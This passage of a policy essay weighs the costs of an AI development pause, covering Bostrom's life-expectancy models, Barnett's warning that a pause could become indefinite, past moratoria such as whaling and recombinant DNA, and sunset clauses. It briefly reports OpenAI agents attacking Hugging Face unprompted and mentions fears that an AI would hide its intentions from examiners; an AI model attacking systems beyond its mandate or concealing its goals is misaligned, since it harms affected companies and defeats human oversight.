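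Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what existing people want. He does not expect the average person to accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. A defender of the model could say that people are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls acting on that claim a kind of paternalism, and he rejects it when pursuing longer lives means accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies.

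People also care about what happens to others after their own deaths. Bostrom discusses this concern only among people who are already alive. Grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, and younger people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents, so he expects the two to roughly cancel out. His discussion leaves out the many people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died. Bostrom agreed that such a preference would matter but said it belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

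Häggström's last objection is that developers should have the consent of a solid majority before they launch superintelligence, though he accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. Patients choose whether to have surgery, but if a company launches superintelligence, billions of people are affected without having agreed to it. When a reader raised this point, Bostrom replied that someone can analyse the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. That is true, but it means that a company would not have permission to go ahead just because the calculation was very favourable.

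Another reader found a disturbing implication in one of Bostrom's footnotes, which says that *x* could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies instead of the chance that everyone does. The simplest model then treats a 97% chance of extinction as no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is 42 years in both cases, slightly more than the present 40. Hardly anyone would accept the second option. Yet for anyone who cares even a little about future generations, the first is worse, because the 3% who survive in the second could have descendants.

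Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy on its assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that his later models add some of what it leaves out. He also suggested that killing people might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the results were the same. The reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages, such as the 32% above. The objection is a strong reason not to decide by average life expectancy alone, though it does not refute Bostrom's calculation.

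The models also assume that everyone gets a very long life if superintelligence does not kill everyone. But it might fail to reverse ageing, or its owners might keep the treatments for themselves. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a safe launch gives people 1,400 years, and that otherwise they live for 40 as before. The highest risk of killing everyone that is worth taking then falls from 97% to 77%. If the chance is 1%, it falls to 25%. On these assumptions, a doubtful benefit can justify a large risk, but only because the benefit would be so large. The models also leave out outcomes worse than death, such as a permanent tyranny that controls a superintelligence.

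Finally, people might get some of the benefits without superintelligence. Researchers can use existing models during a pause, and medicine would continue to improve without AI. Bostrom accepts that this would change how long to wait. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence if people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years. In the simplified model, cutting the background hazard from 2.5% to 0.5% lengthens the wait from nine years to more than 23.

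Bostrom doubts that this will happen soon, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. But treatments designed by a superintelligence might need trials too, whereas in his models the death rate falls on the day of the launch. If those trials took ten years, people would die during them whatever the launch date, so the best date would stay much the same. But fewer of the people alive today would live to benefit, so a high risk of killing them would be harder to justify.

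### Side effects of a pause

In practice, nobody controls the launch date, although all these calculations treat it as something people can choose. Bostrom lists many ways that trying to delay it could go wrong.

A pause could shift AI development elsewhere. If careful companies stop, less scrupulous ones might carry on, or development might continue in secret or in countries that refuse to cooperate. A pause that exempts national security could push AI research into the military, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in weapons. This could make a pause useless even on an impersonal view. The simplified model assumes that the risk falls during the wait, but the risk may rise if a careful developer only gives up its place to a careless one.

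Another side effect is that computing power would accumulate. Manufacturers would keep making chips during a halt to training, and researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. Companies could use all of these chips and methods at once when the pause ended. If the available computing power doubled every year, a developer's first training run after a three-year pause could use eight times as much as before. The resulting model might be far more capable than any people had experience with.

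Governments could prevent such a jump by raising the limit on training runs gradually after the pause, or by restricting chip production during it. But restricting chip production requires much more enforcement. Bostrom lists a powerful control apparatus as a danger because it could push the world towards totalitarianism. A pause strict enough to prevent displacement and stockpiling would therefore carry this risk.

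Like Davidson, Bostrom worries that pausing too early would make people less willing to pause again. Warnings can lose credibility even without a pause, if governments ignore them and no catastrophe follows.

Bostrom also lists some effects that are more familiar from ordinary regulation. Officials might write rules that create paperwork and slow useful applications without reducing the serious risks. A pause might cause a recession, or countries might accuse one another of cheating. The campaign for a pause might make the subject so partisan that legislators could no longer pass moderate safety laws. During the pause, people would remain exposed to dangers from existing AI that better AI might have helped control.

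The form of the pause determines which of these problems are most likely. Bostrom thinks the least risky form is for the leading developer to pause while its rivals catch up. This requires no new authority and leaves little time for work to move elsewhere. But he estimates that nobody leads by more than a few months, so such a pause would be short. A moratorium imposed by one government could last longer, but it would bring more bureaucracy and a greater risk of military exemptions. An international agreement with inspections could cover the military too, though it would need the most enforcement. He also worries that a pause could become a permanent ban.

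Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these effects are. Some would happen without a pause, since countries already compete over AI and armies already develop it. Only the harm that a pause adds counts against it. He also acknowledges possible good side effects, such as more money for safety research. The list is mainly useful for designing a pause, because it identifies the problems that a treaty or law would have to solve.

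### How the cost compares with past delays

The 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 31 million in six months. Most of them would die with or without a pause, so counting them all as its victims would be a serious mistake. The number of deaths a pause would cause depends on how many the delayed AI would have prevented, how likely it was to work safely, and how much later its benefits would arrive.

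About 62 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths and has an even chance of arriving safely. If each year of pause delayed those benefits by only six months, because other research continues, it would lead to 62 million × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.5 million deaths. That is more than a thousand times the 1,100 yearly deaths that Jarvis and colleagues attributed to Germany's nuclear phase-out in their earlier draft. Even if every assumption were much more pessimistic, the estimate could still be higher than for most past precautionary delays.

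The estimate is also much weaker than the one by Jarvis and colleagues, who worked from power-plant records. The tenth, the even chance and the six months are guesses, and any of them could be close to zero. If the next generation of models did little for medicine, a short pause would delay almost no cures. It would then be more like the American delay over thalidomide, in which patients lost very little by waiting.

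The harm that delay could prevent is larger too, because a catastrophe that kills everyone would take 8.2 billion lives. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year, the first year of waiting reduces it by nearly 5 percentage points. That saves about 390 million lives on average, far more than the 62 million people who die each year from all causes. If the risk starts at 5%, the first year saves only about 39 million. In that case, waiting would lose more lives than it saved if superintelligence would have prevented nearly all deaths, but not if it would have prevented only a tenth of them.

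None of the past delays combined such large and uncertain harms on both sides. A pause would most resemble them in how the harm builds up. Like the children who needed vitamin A, the people waiting for better medicine die a few at a time for as long as the delay lasts, while the benefit of further caution may shrink. With a starting risk of 50%, the twentieth year of a pause still saves nearly 60 million lives on average, but the thirtieth saves only about 20 million. If safety research stalls completely, people keep dying during each additional year of waiting, and the wait saves nobody who would live to see a launch.

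## Would a temporary pause become permanent?

A six-month halt to frontier training might delay very few cures, but a permanent halt would prevent all the cures that further training could bring. Most people who call for a pause want it to end, but other people would help decide when. One danger Bostrom lists is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that governments keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent.

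Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) gives the fullest argument for taking seriously the danger that a temporary pause would become permanent. Barnett wrote it for an Effective Altruism Forum debate in which, according to Astral Codex Ten, every participant thought AI was dangerous.

### What Barnett predicted

Barnett put the chance at between 10% and 50% that society will place legal restrictions on advanced AI that do both of the following:

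- delay its spread by more than ten years compared with a world without restrictions;
- have no fixed, predictable end date, though they need not last forever.

He defined advanced AI as AI that can automate nearly all human intellectual work for under $25 per equivalent hour of human thinking. A twelve-year ban with a published end date would not count. Neither would a halt that delayed slightly better chatbots but hardly changed when advanced AI arrived.

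The range includes bans that governments intend from the start to be lasting, so it is not an estimate of how often short pauses turn into long ones. When a reader took Barnett to mean that a short pause was very likely to become indefinite, he answered that he found this only "somewhat plausible".

He described three routes to a lasting halt. Governments could legislate one openly, as many have done for human cloning. They could extend a pause that was supposed to be short. Or they could regulate AI so strictly that nobody could develop it in practice, as he thinks the United States did with nuclear power.

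His example of an extended pause is Germany's nuclear moratorium. After Fukushima, Angela Merkel's government ordered the country's oldest reactors offline for three months, and they never restarted. But Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power long before Fukushima, so the moratorium mostly returned the country to an earlier policy.

A critic of pausing could build the following argument from Barnett's essay:

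1. A pause that starts as temporary would last.
2. A pause that lasted would do more harm than good.
3. Therefore, nobody should seek a temporary pause.

Barnett argued that a lasting pause would probably do net harm. He thought it only plausible that a temporary pause would be extended, and he was "quite uncertain" about the merits of a brief one.

### Would a lasting pause need a police state?

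Barnett thought a lasting pause would be harmful mainly because of the power needed to enforce it. Each country would gain by breaking an agreement to pause. Governments have repeatedly tried to close tax havens, but the havens survive because the countries that run them profit from them. Advanced AI could be worth far more than a tax haven, perhaps enough to make one country richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

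Cheating on a pause would also become cheaper. By Barnett's figures, the price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, and researchers in computer vision had been halving the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. If both trends continued during a pause, the cost of training a given model would halve roughly every seven months. A model that cost $1 billion to train at the start would cost about $1 million six years later. Inspectors able to watch a few giant data centres could not watch everyone with that much money.

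To prevent this, a government would have to restrict research as well as chips. New training methods often come from small experiments and published papers, so Barnett expected enforcement to require global monitoring and police powers over what people normally consider free speech. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a worldwide police state. He also thought the distrust such a state created might outlast the pause, as the political differences between eastern and western Germany have outlasted communism.

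Barnett accepted that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, and said he would weigh the choice differently if a catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the case for catastrophe was abstract and had little support from the behaviour of real systems. That view is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face unprompted, although one attack on a company is far from evidence that catastrophe is imminent.

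His prediction about enforcement depends heavily on how fast research would continue. One reader objected that if a ban made chips ten times more expensive, it would also remove much of the profit that pays for better chips. If researchers stopped finding better training methods and only chips improved, halving in price every two and a half years, training costs would take about 25 years to fall from $1 billion to $1 million, instead of six. Enforcing a ten-year pause might then require little more than inspecting large data centres.

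Several participants thought a police state was unlikely because people would give up the pause first. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, called the worry about world dictatorship silly. He argued that treaties usually fail because countries do not sign them or do not comply, and that people who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops. Barnett thought this confidence was misplaced because about 26% of the world's population already lives in what political scientists call closed autocracies.

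In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose thought the world would probably never achieve a global pause that did what its supporters want, and that the institutions needed to enforce one would make permanent tyranny too likely. Both claims can be true, but each makes the other less important. For example, if a global pause is very unlikely, so is any tyranny that might result from enforcing it.

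### Technologies that stopped without one

Jeffrey Heninger, in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* (2023), replied that ordinary laws and institutions have often stopped a technology for decades while the rest of society carried on. In his example, someone told in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might guess that a war or an economic collapse was coming. Instead, regulators made new plants too expensive, and the economy grew through other industries. Like Alexander's version of this history, Heninger's leaves out the reactors already on order.

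Heninger also cites geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), where opposition has prevented even much of the research, and the genetic modification of human embryos. China arrested the only scientist known to have brought a pregnancy with modified embryos to term. Heninger thinks research seldom simply moves abroad when one country restricts it. Innovation depends on clusters of skilled people, investors and suppliers, which take a long time to build and tend to break up when regulators drive them out. Copying a finished technology is much easier than inventing one, so he expects laws to be better at preventing an invention than at preventing its spread.

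Heninger acknowledged that AI researchers can work remotely, that anyone can copy a finished model, and that AI might be unusually profitable. But several stages of the chip supply chain have only one or a few companies that can do the most advanced work, so governments would have few firms to watch. Heninger also expected training methods to improve much more slowly once money and talent moved to other industries.

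Most of his evidence concerns halts of about 50 years. He thought persuasion would matter more than force in a thousand-year pause, because each generation would have to convince the next that the halt was worth keeping. A police state that even its own officials no longer believed in would not survive that long.

Some of the examples are weaker than others. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and secretly kept developing them, as Heninger admits. Many of the others involve technologies that few people were eager to have, whereas hundreds of millions already use AI. Still, Barnett's claim that a halt of several decades would need a police state looks too strong.

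Heninger's reply makes a lasting pause look less terrible, but also more likely. If ordinary institutions can halt a technology for 50 years without much trouble, a pause could easily last longer than its supporters intended.

Heninger and Alexander also disagree about what a future without AI would be like. Alexander expects it to be "short and grim". He thinks it more likely than not that within a century people will be dead, most likely from engineered diseases, or society will have badly decayed. He puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. Heninger thinks the dangers Alexander lists are real, but that their combined probability is nowhere near 50%. Neither estimate rests on much data, and a reader's view of a lasting pause will depend largely on which one seems more accurate.

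Some advocates intend a pause to be very long. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), Rob Bensinger wrote that a long pause is needed because people are "radically unprepared on a technical level" for AI smarter than themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence built eventually. They would not see the possibility of a 30-year pause as a reason to oppose one, because they doubt that anyone could make the technology safe much sooner.

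### Why a short pause might be extended

Barnett's first reason to expect an extension is the standard of proof. Many people fear that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination. If the law required a company to prove that its model was not hiding its intentions, Barnett doubted that anyone could do so in six months, and thought it might take decades or even centuries. Officials would then have no proof to show the public when the deadline arrived.

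The computing power that builds up during a pause would also make ending it more dangerous, because AI capability could jump suddenly. Governments that foresaw this might prefer to extend the pause, and the jump would be larger the next time they considered ending it.

People who support a pause for other reasons might want to keep it too. Anton Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* (2026) describes how American proposals to halt data centre construction have brought together people worried about jobs, the environment, the wealth of technology companies and human extinction. Leicht, who works on international AI policy, expects the groups concerned with catastrophe to have the least influence over the details because the others have larger lobbies and more voters, so he concludes that the resulting pause would be badly designed. The same coalition would also make a pause harder to end. A successful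 safety test might satisfy someone who fears a loss of control, but it would give a translator who fears for her job even more reason to oppose the model.

Bostrom suggests that leaders might keep putting off the launch of superintelligence, always preferring to wait a little longer, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water each time he reaches the edge. He adds that this could happen even if each leader were perfectly consistent, because the people in power are seldom very old or very ill. By the time one group was ready to launch, younger successors might have their own reasons to wait.

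In the previous section's simplified timing model, however, new leaders alone would not cause endless delay. People with the same life expectancy all want to launch at the same level of risk, whenever they come to power. If safety research keeps reducing the risk, the risk will eventually fall to that level. Endless delay would require something more, such as leaders who balk like the swimmer or who demand no risk at all.

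### Lifting a pause one kind of system at a time

A government could lift a pause in stages. David Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) proposes that regulators sort future models into those they ban, those that need approval and those that companies may release freely. Safety research would continue as long as it did not involve building dangerous systems. The bans would have no end date, but regulators would relax the rules for a kind of system once experts agreed that it was safe enough. They might allow a model that designs proteins years before they allow one that runs a company unsupervised.

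This answers part of Barnett's argument, because officials would not have to prove that all advanced AI is safe before allowing any of it. The jump in capability would also be smaller if regulators let companies resume gradually. Manheim compared the idea to banning nuclear tests while letting laboratories do the experiments that power stations depend on.

Barnett answered that a moratorium normally means building nothing until it ends, as the 2023 open letter proposed for models more powerful than GPT-4. By that definition, Manheim was defending regulation rather than a moratorium, and Barnett partly favoured regulation too. Behind this dispute over terms is a narrower disagreement about evidence. In the discussion below Barnett's essay, Manheim said restrictions should continue forever on systems that are not "pretty rigorously provably safe". If experts cannot supply that proof for the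 most capable systems, the ban on those systems would last, as Barnett predicts, even while simpler ones returned to the market.

After the debate, Manheim wrote that Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still doubted a restriction would stay in force indefinitely once everybody agreed it was irrelevant. His doubt seems reasonable, but a restriction can last a long time because people disagree about whether it is irrelevant.

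### Why a pause might collapse instead

Competition between countries makes a pause more likely to end early. Belrose argued that a pause loses its purpose once countries outside it catch up, so their progress sets a deadline for the countries inside. Leicht thinks a single country that refused to join could attract the computing power, talent and investment that had left the others. The same incentives led Barnett to predict a police state, but governments could instead respond to them by ending the pause.

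The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Barnett lists the 1958 moratorium among those that later became indefinite bans, because a 1963 treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere. But the moratorium lasted less than three years, and the treaty still allowed underground tests.

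How likely a pause is to last depends on who is pausing. A leading company's pause could hardly become permanent, because rivals would catch up. Bostrom thinks a government's moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a political movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. He worries most about a tightly enforced international agreement, because it would stop AI development everywhere.

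A pause agreement that covers every major developer is the best protection against a careless rival, but it is also the kind most likely to outlast its purpose. A looser agreement would be easier to leave, but when it ended, companies might rush to train their largest models before regulators were ready.

### How five past moratoria ended

Barnett's examples show that temporary bans sometimes last, but other temporary bans have ended. The table compares five cases. Two involve gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous or more transmissible to study it.

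| Moratorium | Trigger | Stated term | Review duty | Default at the deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research, 1974–75 | Plans to put DNA from a tumour virus into gut bacteria | Until scientists understood the hazards or could contain them | International meeting in early 1975 | No deadline; compliance was voluntary | Ended after seven months; safety rules replaced it |
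| H5N1 flu research, 2012–13 | Two laboratories made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets | 60 days | None binding | Lapse | Researchers extended it, then ended it after a year |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories | Until the government adopted a new policy | Risk assessment and expert advice | Continue | Ended after three years; case-by-case review replaced it |
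| Commercial whaling, decided 1982 | Overhunting | None | Assessment by 1990 | Continue | Still in force; Norway, Iceland and Japan have hunted outside it |
| Genetically modified crops in Switzerland, since 2005 | Popular vote | Five years | None in the original measure | Lapse | Parliament has repeatedly extended it, most recently to the end of 2030 |

The planned length of the five pauses was a poor guide to how long they lasted. The flu researchers promised to stop for 60 days but stopped for a year, because governments needed longer to decide what safeguards to require. Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium that is still in force more than 20 years later. The halt to recombinant DNA research had no end date, yet it was the shortest of the five.

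### Recombinant DNA: a moratorium that ended

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to insert DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. The biologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan and called Berg to ask what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg put off the experiment.

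Two years later, other scientists in California found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA from different species, and many laboratories could soon do what Berg had planned. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year.

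Nobody could enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar on the California coast and agreed on precautions that increased with the suspected danger. They had not established that the experiments were safe, which nobody could have done in seven months. Researchers could do the least risky experiments in an ordinary laboratory, riskier ones required sealed rooms or specially weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous remained off limits.

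This meant scientists no longer had to prove that an experiment was harmless, only that they could contain it if it was not. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research in the United States, turned the agreement into formal guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as experiments went ahead without the feared harm.

The public had little part in the agreement. But in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected to Harvard's plans for a new laboratory and stopped the riskier experiments for three months, then three more. A panel of residents who didn't work in the field heard evidence from both sides and recommended letting the research proceed with extra safeguards. The council agreed in early 1977. So a moratorium can end even when the people deciding have nothing to gain from the research, at least if they have a specific proposal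 to consider.

### Commercial whaling: a moratorium that did not

By the 1970s hunters had nearly wiped out several species of large whale. The member governments of the International Whaling Commission set the limits on hunting, and for decades they had set them far too high. Many countries that did not hunt whales joined the commission in the years before 1982. That year its members voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season.

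The decision required the commission, by 1990 at the latest, to assess the effects on whale populations and consider setting other limits. But the limits would stay at zero unless three quarters of the voting members agreed to change them.

The commission's scientists worked out how to calculate safe catches from surveys of whale numbers and records of past hunting, and used computer simulations to test how well the method worked when the data contained errors. The method would have kept the catch limit at zero for badly depleted populations and allowed some hunting of abundant ones, such as certain minke whale populations. In 1993 Philip Hammond, the chairman of the scientific committee, resigned because the commission had not adopted the committee's recommendation.

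The commission accepted the method in 1994, but its members decided not to use it until they had also agreed on inspections. They had good reason to want inspections, since the Soviet Union had killed more than 100,000 whales without reporting them. The talks failed after more than a decade. By then several governments, including Australia's, opposed commercial whaling on principle, so no survey of whale numbers would have changed their vote.

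In 2006 the International Whaling Commission declared, by a majority of one vote, that its moratorium on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, because lifting the moratorium required a three-quarters majority. Japan proposed a return to limited commercial whaling in 2018, lost by 41 votes to 27, and left the commission the next year. Norway had already resumed whaling in 1993 under a formal objection to the moratorium, and Iceland had resumed in 2006.

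The whaling moratorium lasted without a police state to enforce it, even though some hunters kept whaling. Many people think it should have lasted. Several whale populations have recovered strongly, and few people need the meat that was lost. A temporary measure that becomes permanent isn't necessarily a mistake, but an AI pause that lasted as long could be far more harmful.

### What made the difference

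The moratoria on recombinant DNA and H5N1 research ended partly because the researchers who had stopped work also decided when to restart. They wanted to do the experiments, and every month of delay held up their own research. In the whaling commission, most of the governments that voted to keep the ban had no whaling industry, so they lost nothing by renewing it, and renewal pleased their voters.

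Swiss politics works in a similar way. Farmers can advertise their crops as free of genetic modification, which many shoppers prefer, and few of the modified crops on the world market would suit small Swiss farms. In 2012 a national research programme reported that it had found no particular danger to health or the environment from growing modified plants, but parliament extended the moratorium again. The findings had removed the safety reason for the moratorium, but the commercial and political reasons remained.

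It also mattered whether rules were ready to replace the pause. The Asilomar scientists left with graded safety precautions that laboratories could adopt. The American government lifted its halt on gain-of-function funding on the day it published a procedure for reviewing such projects one by one. The Swiss government drafted rules in 2013 for growing genetically modified and ordinary crops near one another, but they met wide opposition and never took effect. In whaling, a scientific method was not enough because the parties could not also agree on how to check compliance.

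Even a replacement policy may not settle the matter for good. An earlier halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research ended in 2017, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new one, to last until officials had written a stricter policy. Some of his supporters believed that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

By these measures, a pause that AI companies impose on themselves resembles the recombinant DNA moratorium, because the companies lose revenue while they wait and would probably resume as soon as they had an acceptable reason. A ban by a legislature worried about jobs would be closer to the Swiss case. But pausing AI would cost a country far more than going without a maize variety costs Switzerland, especially if rivals were growing rich from AI, so voters might lose patience sooner.

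### Why five cases do not give a probability

Two of the five moratoria (40%) are still in force, but five cases are too few to give a precise estimate of the chance that an AI pause would last. Even if these five were a random sample of all past moratoria, a statistician who started with no view about the true rate could conclude only that it probably lay between about 12% and 78%.

They are also far from a random sample. People remember a moratorium because it led to a famous meeting or because campaigners still argue about it, while thousands of local bans on building or fishing have expired without anyone writing their history. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* describes a "surprising array of cases" in which people held back from a technology. Collecting only cases of restraint shows that it is possible, but not how often it fails. Barnett's list has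 a similar weakness, because he chose its examples to illustrate two types of moratorium.

Using these cases also requires judging which ones resemble AI. If AI is most like laboratory research, the cases suggest a short pause, since all three research pauses in the table ended within about three years, though two of them covered much the same flu experiments and are hardly independent. If it is most like a product that many voters distrust, the Swiss case suggests a long pause. If it is most like a military technology, the nuclear test moratorium suggests that a rival will break the pause. Frontier AI has features of all three, and counting past cases cannot determine how much weight each comparison should get.

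Barnett's range of 10% to 50% is therefore a personal judgement, as he presents it. The history makes it hard to defend a probability near zero or near 100% that a government ban would become permanent, and it is better evidence of which kinds of pause are likely to last than of how many will.

### Should people still seek a short pause?

Suppose a short pause that ended on time would do some good, and call that gain *G*. Suppose a lasting one would do net harm *L*, and let *c* be the chance that seeking the first produces the second. The attempt is worthwhile on average if:

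(1 − *c*) × *G* > *c* × *L*

A short pause is worth seeking only if *c*, the chance that it becomes a lasting one, is below *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the benefit of a short pause and *L* is the harm of a lasting one. The limit is 10% if the harm is nine times the benefit, and 50% if the two are equal. Bensinger thinks a long pause would also be good, so on that view there is no harm to weigh against the benefit.

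Barnett's range cannot simply replace *c* in this formula, because some of the lasting bans he has in mind would happen without a short pause first, for example after an AI disaster that frightened the public. Only the bans that a short pause would add should count against it. A short pause could prevent some bans if companies used the time to avoid such a disaster. It could also add some by giving a government the inspectors and legal powers it would need for a longer ban.

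Manheim argued that it would be foolhardy to refuse to build a "stop button" merely because people might never need it. Governments could prepare to halt training without halting it now. The value of this preparation depends on whether they could also end a halt, and the whaling commission shows how a minority can keep a ban in place for decades.

Critics of a pause also have to consider whether their alternatives would end any sooner. Barnett was sympathetic to requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance and to obtain licences for powerful systems before deploying them. A company could proceed under these rules if it satisfied an insurer or a regulator, so they are less drastic than a halt to all training. But if nobody can obtain a licence, development stops just as it would under a moratorium, and Barnett himself described this as one way an indefinite pause could come about.

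## How review points, sunset clauses and stopping rules work

The whaling commission set a date for reviewing its moratorium, and the moratorium has outlasted that date by more than 35 years. A date helps only if someone must then do something they could otherwise have avoided. Review points, sunset clauses and stopping rules are all meant to create that obligation, though each can fail to do so.

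### Review points

A review point guards against a restriction staying in force for years just because nobody has put it on an agenda. But it only requires the people in charge to consider whether to keep the restriction. If a committee meets, reads a report and decides nothing, the restriction stays in force.

A review can also come too late. Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 called for a parliamentary review after three years. Its powers to compel testimony at investigative hearings and to detain suspects preventively would expire unless Parliament extended them. According to IRPP's *Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-terrorism Law*, two committees wrote long and in many places substantive reports but delivered them late, and their work had little influence on the bitter, sometimes simplistic debate in February 2007 over extending the two powers. Parliament let both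 powers lapse, then restored them in 2013.

### Provisional measures in trade law

The best-known legal model for a temporary precaution is in the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement. It covers the rules by which governments protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. A country may not normally keep such a rule without sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.7 is the exception, and UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, divides it into four conditions:

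- the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient;
- the government bases its measure on the information available;
- it tries to obtain the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk;
- it reviews the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

Japan failed the last two conditions in a case the WTO's Appellate Body decided in 1999. To keep out the codling moth, Japan made exporters prove that their pest treatment worked on each variety of a fruit separately. The judges found that Japan had not looked for evidence that varieties responded differently to treatment. They also held that a reasonable period for review depends on how hard the evidence is to get. Since this evidence would have been fairly easy to collect, about four years was too long.

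The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) interprets the same rule for the European Union. It treats a measure as provisional because the measure depends on the state of scientific knowledge, not because it has a time limit. The reasonable period includes the time scientists need to do the research and then assess the risk, but governments should not use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse long delays.

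The Communication also gives guidelines for precaution in general. Officials should compare the costs of acting and not acting, and should not aim for zero risk. They should keep a measure for as long as the data are incomplete or inconclusive and society considers the risk too high.

Because both of those conditions must hold, a measure should end when either one fails. A government could lift a restriction while scientists were still unsure, if the public had come to accept the remaining risk. This makes restrictions easier to lift than if governments had to wait for proof of safety. But the data on almost any hazard are incomplete in some way, so the decision will usually depend on whether society considers the risk too high. The Commission calls that judgment a political responsibility, and a government that dislikes the activity never has to decide that the risk has become acceptable.

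A government can also avoid review by never formally adopting a measure. Between 1999 and 2003, the European Union held up approvals of genetically modified products without declaring a moratorium, so there was no formal decision for anyone to review. A WTO panel did not rule against the delay until 2006.

Unlike strong precaution, Article 5.7 requires the government that imposed the restriction to look for the evidence. This matters for AI because a halt to training could prevent a company from producing the evidence that would end the halt.

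Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, argued that a government that refuses to do the research has broken its duty to investigate but was still entitled to take the measure, so the remedy is to require the research. This keeps the protection in place while the evidence is missing, but exporters must wait for a study that the government may be in no hurry to finish.

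### Sunset clauses

Gersen (2007) pointed out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if legislators do nothing. The difference is large in practice because passing any law is hard. An American president can veto a repeal, so ending a permanent law that the president wants to keep takes two thirds of both chambers. If the law has a sunset clause, a majority in either chamber can end it by refusing to renew it.

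A president who favoured an AI pause could protect a permanent law by vetoing its repeal. If the law had an expiry date instead, a president who opposed the pause could veto its renewal, and supporters would need two thirds of both houses of Congress to override the veto.

The argument for sunset clauses is old. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in the *Federalist Papers*. He thought it would make Congress publicly debate the need for an army at least every two years and give the opposition a regular chance to raise the alarm. Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously right, because a temporary law may be easier to pass and legislators may examine it less carefully when they renew it.

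A sunset clause can also end a measure while the danger remains. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse despite proposals to make it permanent. Nobody had to show that the weapons had become less dangerous. An AI pause could end the same way if the legislature were deadlocked when the pause came up for renewal. Companies that expected it to lapse would have a reason to delay, and might withhold unfavorable test results until the deadline had passed.

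The opposite failure is that legislators renew a pause out of habit. Suppose a pause runs for two years at a time, and legislators have a 90% chance of renewing it at each deadline. The expected number of terms is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the pause lasts 20 years on average. About half of such pauses would end within 14 years, but about a third would last more than 20. With a 50% chance of renewal, the average would be four years, and with a 98% chance it would be 100 years.

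Shorter terms do not necessarily shorten the pause. One-year terms would halve its average length, from 20 years to 10, if the chance of renewal stayed at 90%. But legislators who vote on the same thing every year may pay less attention to it, and if the chance of renewal rose to 95%, the average would be 20 years again.

Legislators may also renew a measure they dislike because letting it lapse would be worse. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models this process and concludes that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would apply after a lapse, not on the temporary policy itself. Suppose most legislators want to replace an AI pause with a licensing scheme but prefer the pause to no rules. If nobody has drafted the scheme by the deadline, they will vote to renew the pause. Gain-of-function funding resumed in 2017 on the day a replacement policy appeared, which fits this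 account.

### Do legislators really reconsider?

Most of the evidence comes from anti-terrorism laws, which legislatures often pass in haste and make temporary for that reason. Lauenroth (2025) takes a favourable view of sunset clauses in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*. His example is Section 702, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. After reports that people within the FBI had misused it, the power came up for renewal in December 2023. Congress extended it for only four months, debated it again, and renewed it for two years in the early hours of the morning after it had expired. Although the power was renewed, Lauenroth considers this a real public debate in which the government had to justify its powers.

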